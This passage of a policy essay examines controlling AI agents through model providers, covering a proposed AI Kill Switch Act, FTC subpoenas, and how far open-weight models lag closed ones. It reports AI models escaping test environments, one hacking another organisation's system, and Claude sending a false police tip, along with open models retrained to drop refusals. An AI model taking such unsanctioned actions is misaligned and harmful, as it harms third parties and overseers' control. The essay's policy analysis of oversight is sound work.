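In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Senator John Kennedy's bill would leave the companies in control of the switch, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order that month telling state officials to advance a state kill switch. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes two AI-safety groups in favour of the federal version.

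### When the provider is also the principal

Enforcement through a model provider normally involves two parties, a customer who set the agent running and a provider who can stop it. In the testing incidents of 2026, one company was usually both, as OpenAI was in the Hugging Face break-in. Meta's case differed slightly because it also involved an independent testing firm. The firm had misconfigured a test, and a model that Meta was developing got onto the internet and hacked another organisation's system, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

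A less harmful incident shows the double role. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed the incident in October, along with other unintended actions Claude had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

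Giving the police false information is normally a crime only if the person giving it knows it is false, and nobody at Anthropic had meant to send the tip. A negligence claim would be more promising, if the police could show that the tip had caused them a loss. Anthropic would be the defendant because it was the principal. As the provider, it could also stop the model, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Because Anthropic was both principal and provider, no regulator had to choose between threatening the principal with liability and relying on the provider to stop the agent.

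If a customer had been running Claude, the police would have had to get the customer's name from Anthropic, and Anthropic would have had to find one false tip among an enormous number of requests. Anthropic took two months to deal with a tip that came from its own use of the model, which gives reason to doubt that a provider would quickly notice small harms caused by strangers.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has begun to investigate providers. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.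 Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

The FTC is relying on its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices, which it used against Amazon over children's purchases in other companies' apps. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. So the FTC would not need to show that a model intended anything. It could compare what a company told customers about its safeguards with the company's own incident records.

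The FTC's power over unfair or deceptive practices applies most clearly when a customer relied on a false promise of safety. Hugging Face was a third party to OpenAI's test, so a claim on its behalf would have to rest on unfairness. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It usually obtains an order, and seeks fines if the company breaks it. A subpoena is only a demand for evidence, and the FTC may find no violation.

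### Models that nobody can recall

All these measures work only if the model stays on the provider's machines. A ban or shutdown order has no effect on an open-weight model that somebody has already downloaded. People can also retrain such a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

The AI Kill Switch Act barely deals with open-weight models. When updating the bill's definitions, DHS would have to consider how a company makes its weights available. But the bill's duties fall on companies that serve a model to others, and an order could close only the official service. In August Lieu argued that Congress should hurry because advanced closed-weight models were already breaking into companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu). Open models have also broken out of test environments, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*.

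The effect of a provider's refusal therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

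Suppose closed models have been able to carry out some kind of crime for m months, and open-weight models lag by L months. Refusal can then keep the ability from a determined criminal for another

max(0, L − m)

months. Take an attack on software that closed models first managed in October 2026. With a lag of six to seven months, open-weight models should manage it in April or May 2027. If closed models could already do it in March 2026, the delay had run out by October.

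A model provider can no longer stop the false invoices by banning the man, because open-weight models have been able to write a convincing business email for years. He can switch to one of these and carry on, though it will cost him some money and be less convenient.

The lags are averages over many tests, so an open-weight model may catch up sooner on the one skill a criminal needs. A single release can also close much of the gap. Congress has little influence over the size of the gap because the leading open-weight model, Kimi, is Chinese. Criminals could still download it if Congress stopped American companies from publishing weights.

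Many wrongdoers do not take the trouble, however. The Russian and Iranian operators could have used an open-weight model that nobody could take away, but they chose ChatGPT even though they had to disguise their location and risked a ban. A better or easier service attracts criminals as well as honest customers, and the provider can watch them while they use it. So refusal is probably worth more in practice than the formula implies, at least against people who are lazy or in a hurry.

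### What defenders can do with the delay

Supporters of control through providers also reply that a six-month delay can be enough if defenders use the time to fix what the new models could attack. OpenAI and Anthropic both release some models to selected partners first, as The Next Web notes, so those partners get a longer lead than the gap between public models suggests.

Suppose a closed model makes it possible to find a serious flaw in a widely used program. The program's maker gets early access to the model and needs two months to find the flaw and issue an update. After that, half of the machines that are still vulnerable install the update each month. If criminals have to wait three months for an open-weight model that can find the flaw, half of the machines are still exposed when they get it. If they have to wait six months, only one machine in sixteen is still exposed, which reduces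 the number of targets by almost 90 per cent.

Some evidence suggests that defenders can use such a lead. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a group of companies including Microsoft, Apple and Google access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. The model quickly found thousands of serious flaws, one of which had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. But repairs still took people's time, and developers had fixed less than 1 per cent of the flaws at the time of the announcement.

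Installing the repairs takes longer still. Microsoft issued an update almost two months before the WannaCry attack exploited the flaw in May 2017. So many machines still lacked the update that the attack hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. In the example above, half of the remaining machines get the update each month. If only a fifth do, 41 per cent are still exposed after six months, and the longer delay helps much less.

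The case for buying time is therefore good for software that a few large companies maintain and update automatically, but weaker for a hospital with old equipment. Buying time does nothing about fraud that needs no software flaw. A company can already defend itself against false invoices by phoning its suppliers before it pays into a new account.
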